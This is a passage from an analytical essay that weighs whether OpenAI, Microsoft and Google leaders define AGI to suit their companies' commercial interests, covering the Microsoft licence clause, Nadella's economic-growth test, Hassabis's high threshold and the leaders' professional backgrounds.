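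A company that wanted to declare AGI early would also have set an easier threshold than outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In late 2026 the best models still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans", suits an early declaration better, and it is the one The Next Web gives beside Brockman's claim. OpenAI was using that wording by 2023, long before Astra but after Microsoft had invested, so, unlike with the charter, the dates don't rule out a commercial motive.

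People with no commercial interest in AGI have defined it much as OpenAI's charter does. Gubrud's 1997 definition, for example, also depended on whether a machine could take over people's work.

All this bears more on why OpenAI chose the charter's definition than on why the company kept it. The definition was vague enough to give the board a great deal of discretion, which was valuable after 2019. For almost seven years, OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "most".

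Until April 2026, OpenAI clearly stood to gain from AGI arriving early, and it still gains from people believing that AGI is near. This interest can't explain the charter's wording, because the charter doesn't set a low threshold for AGI. The looser standards that OpenAI's leaders use in interviews sometimes do. Altman and Brockman would plausibly talk about AGI less often or more precisely if OpenAI didn't need so much money, but this is unproven.

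### What Microsoft gained from late AGI

Microsoft's interest was the reverse of OpenAI's. Microsoft kept everything the contract gave it as long as nobody could show that AGI had arrived, so its ideal standard was one that OpenAI couldn't meet before the licence ran out.

Nadella's test is such a standard, and of all the definitions it best matches its company's interests. When he proposed it in February 2025, the licence ran until 2030. For AGI to arrive by then, the world economy would have had to start growing about three times as fast as usual within five years. Nadella said later that year that AI might take 20 or 25 years to produce visible growth. On that estimate, AGI would arrive in about 2045 at the earliest, long after Microsoft could have lost anything by it.

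The match matters less than it seems to, because Nadella's test is not known to have been part of the contract, which had its own definitions. At most, the test helped Microsoft argue for keeping its rights. If companies' claims to have built AGI are "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as Nadella put it, it seems unreasonable for one company to lose its rights because another makes such a claim. This argument was useful to Microsoft, which was trying to remove the clause by the middle of that year.

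Regardless of any clause, Microsoft also has an interest in AI that many people use. Suppose one company sells a brilliant model to 1,000 research laboratories for $2,000 a month each, and another sells a fairly good assistant to 100 million office workers for $20 a month each. The first earns $24 million a year and the second earns $24 billion. Microsoft mostly wants to be the second company. In November 2026 it built Word, Excel and PowerPoint into its Copilot assistant, which Nadella called "the new operating system for work", according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. Microsoft's software for managing AI agents already handles 50 million of them, and the company is adding a feature that links what a business spends on AI to what it gets in return.

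A definition based on economic growth suits Microsoft well, because the economy grows when ordinary businesses use AI, which Microsoft sells to them. A definition based on the most intelligent model would draw attention to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

But Microsoft could also profit if people believed OpenAI had built AGI, because it held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. At the June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $230 billion. If the belief raised the valuation by a tenth, the stake would gain about $23 billion. Nadella puts some of that value at risk when he tells people not to get excited.

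Microsoft's staff haven't always spoken in line with its interest in AGI coming late, either. Its researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Musk quoted them in his lawsuit, and OpenAI could have done the same in a dispute about the clause. If Microsoft had been carefully managing the definition of AGI to protect its licence, it would presumably have asked the researchers to describe GPT-4 differently.

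### Did Nadella change his mind when the clause ended?

When the clause ended in April 2026, Microsoft lost its contractual reason to want AGI to come late. This offers a rough way to check whether that reason was behind Nadella's growth test, because if it was, he could then have dropped the test.

On *Hard Fork* in June, Nadella was still judging AI by economic growth. In July he told CNN that AI had to lift GDP or things would end badly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). His December essay applies a similar idea to a single business. He borrows the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that each further search for information brings a smaller return, and concludes that a firm shouldn't buy more intelligence than a task is worth. Constantin cites one of Nadella's examples, a small program that decides in milliseconds whether a job needs a large model.

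Nadella's tone did change. In February 2026 he said that AI was nowhere close to AGI, and in November he called himself "AGI-pilled", though only about the economy. This shift fits the charge, since a concession that would have been awkward in February had no consequences for Microsoft under the contract by November. But AI also improved a great deal in those nine months, and Nadella does sometimes change his mind in public. Constantin reports that in October Nadella said he had been wrong to expect alignment to come with scale.

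His newer worry is also convenient for Microsoft. Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) reports that in June he warned against the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Slashdot quotes him telling reporters in November that if there were only one firm left, they would all end up as "some affiliate of Anthropic". The subject had come up because Anthropic was releasing more office products, which compete with Microsoft's. Such a monopoly would certainly be a disaster for Microsoft, though he may well be right that it would also be one for democracy.

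The experiment is therefore evidence against the clause as an explanation of the growth test. It is not evidence against Microsoft's interest in wide use as an explanation, because that interest was as strong after April as before. Nadella also can't use the defence available to the charter, because Microsoft already had this interest when he proposed his test, more than five years after it first invested in OpenAI.

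Nadella's definition puts AGI late, which benefited Microsoft. It is unclear whether he would have chosen another definition without that interest. A few months of consistency don't rule out its influence, but Microsoft has no equivalent of OpenAI's reported debate about its paper, in which insiders weighed a definition against a contract.

### What Google gains from a high threshold

Google owns Google DeepMind, so it doesn't need a licence for the laboratory's models, and a clause like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft would have no obvious purpose. Google also earns enough from advertising to depend much less than OpenAI on investors' belief in AGI. Its most plausible interest in the definition is its reputation. If AGI requires every human cognitive capability, Brockman's claim in September was wrong, however well Astra did on benchmarks.

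But the same standard prevents Google from claiming AGI for Gemini, so Google gains only if a rival would otherwise make the claim first. Suppose three laboratories are equally likely to be first across some lower threshold. A competitor would then beat Google two times in three, so Google might prefer a threshold that nobody can reach yet. However, the other two laboratories face the same odds, so this explanation can't show why Hassabis sets a higher standard than Altman does.

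Hassabis hasn't consistently deflated expectations either. In 2025 he told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, according to Goldman, and by October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. Someone who mainly wanted to make OpenAI's claims look foolish would have predicted a later date. When he said at Davos that current systems were nowhere near AGI, he was including Google's.

Levels of AGI is useful to Google in a different way, because it lets the company credit Gemini with "emerging AGI" while Hassabis maintains that nobody has built AGI itself. ChatGPT and Llama 2 got the same grade. The simplest explanation is that the next grade starts at the median skilled adult, and no chatbot of 2023 was close to that across most tasks. A cynic could point out that the shared grade also hid the gap between Google's Bard and OpenAI's best model, which most people considered well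 ahead when Morris and colleagues published the framework in 2023.

The history of the idea also counts against the charge. According to Peter Voss, whom Goldman cites, he, Legg and Goertzel defined AGI in the early 2000s as a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Google did not buy DeepMind until 2014. The 2007 definition contains the two properties that Levels of AGI grades: how well a system does and over how wide a range. Hassabis's standard is close to the requirement, in the definition Voss remembers, that a system be able to learn "any" such task.

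Hassabis's word is the main evidence that his own standard has stayed the same for decades. But people outside Google have reached a similar standard. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, also require an AGI to have every ability on their list.

Some of Hassabis's requirements do match what Google DeepMind sells or is building. He has listed world models among the things AGI still needs, and his laboratory makes one, called Genie. An outsider can't tell from this match whether he chose the requirement to flatter the product or had the product built because he believes AGI needs world models.

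The charge of self-interest is weakest against Google, because its gain from a high threshold is small and uncertain. Hassabis does set a high threshold, but Levels of AGI counts chatbots from 2023 as a form of AGI, so the company hasn't settled on one. There is also good evidence that Legg, at least, would have defined AGI in much the same way if Google had never bought DeepMind.

### Training and profession

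The leaders' careers explain much about their definitions that might otherwise be attributed to their interests. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported that patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain, also had trouble imagining new experiences. So it isn't surprising that he treats the brain as the standard for general intelligence and lists memory and invention among the things machines lack.

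Nadella has spent most of his career selling software to businesses. Customers renew a contract if the software was worth more than it cost, and his test applies the same standard to AI across the whole economy.

Brockman told Stratechery that he became interested in AI when he read Turing's 1950 paper. He admired Turing for admitting that "intelligent" was not well defined and replacing the question with a test people could carry out. The charter similarly replaces intelligence with performance at work. Yet when Brockman said OpenAI had reached AGI, he offered no test and left the matter to the reader. The claim would have been hard to make if he had applied the charter's definition to Astra.

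A leader's career and the company's interests are hard to separate, though, because companies choose leaders whose outlook suits the business. Microsoft's directors are unlikely to have promoted someone who didn't care whether customers used the product. Nadella could be sincere about economic growth and still have a definition that serves Microsoft's interests.
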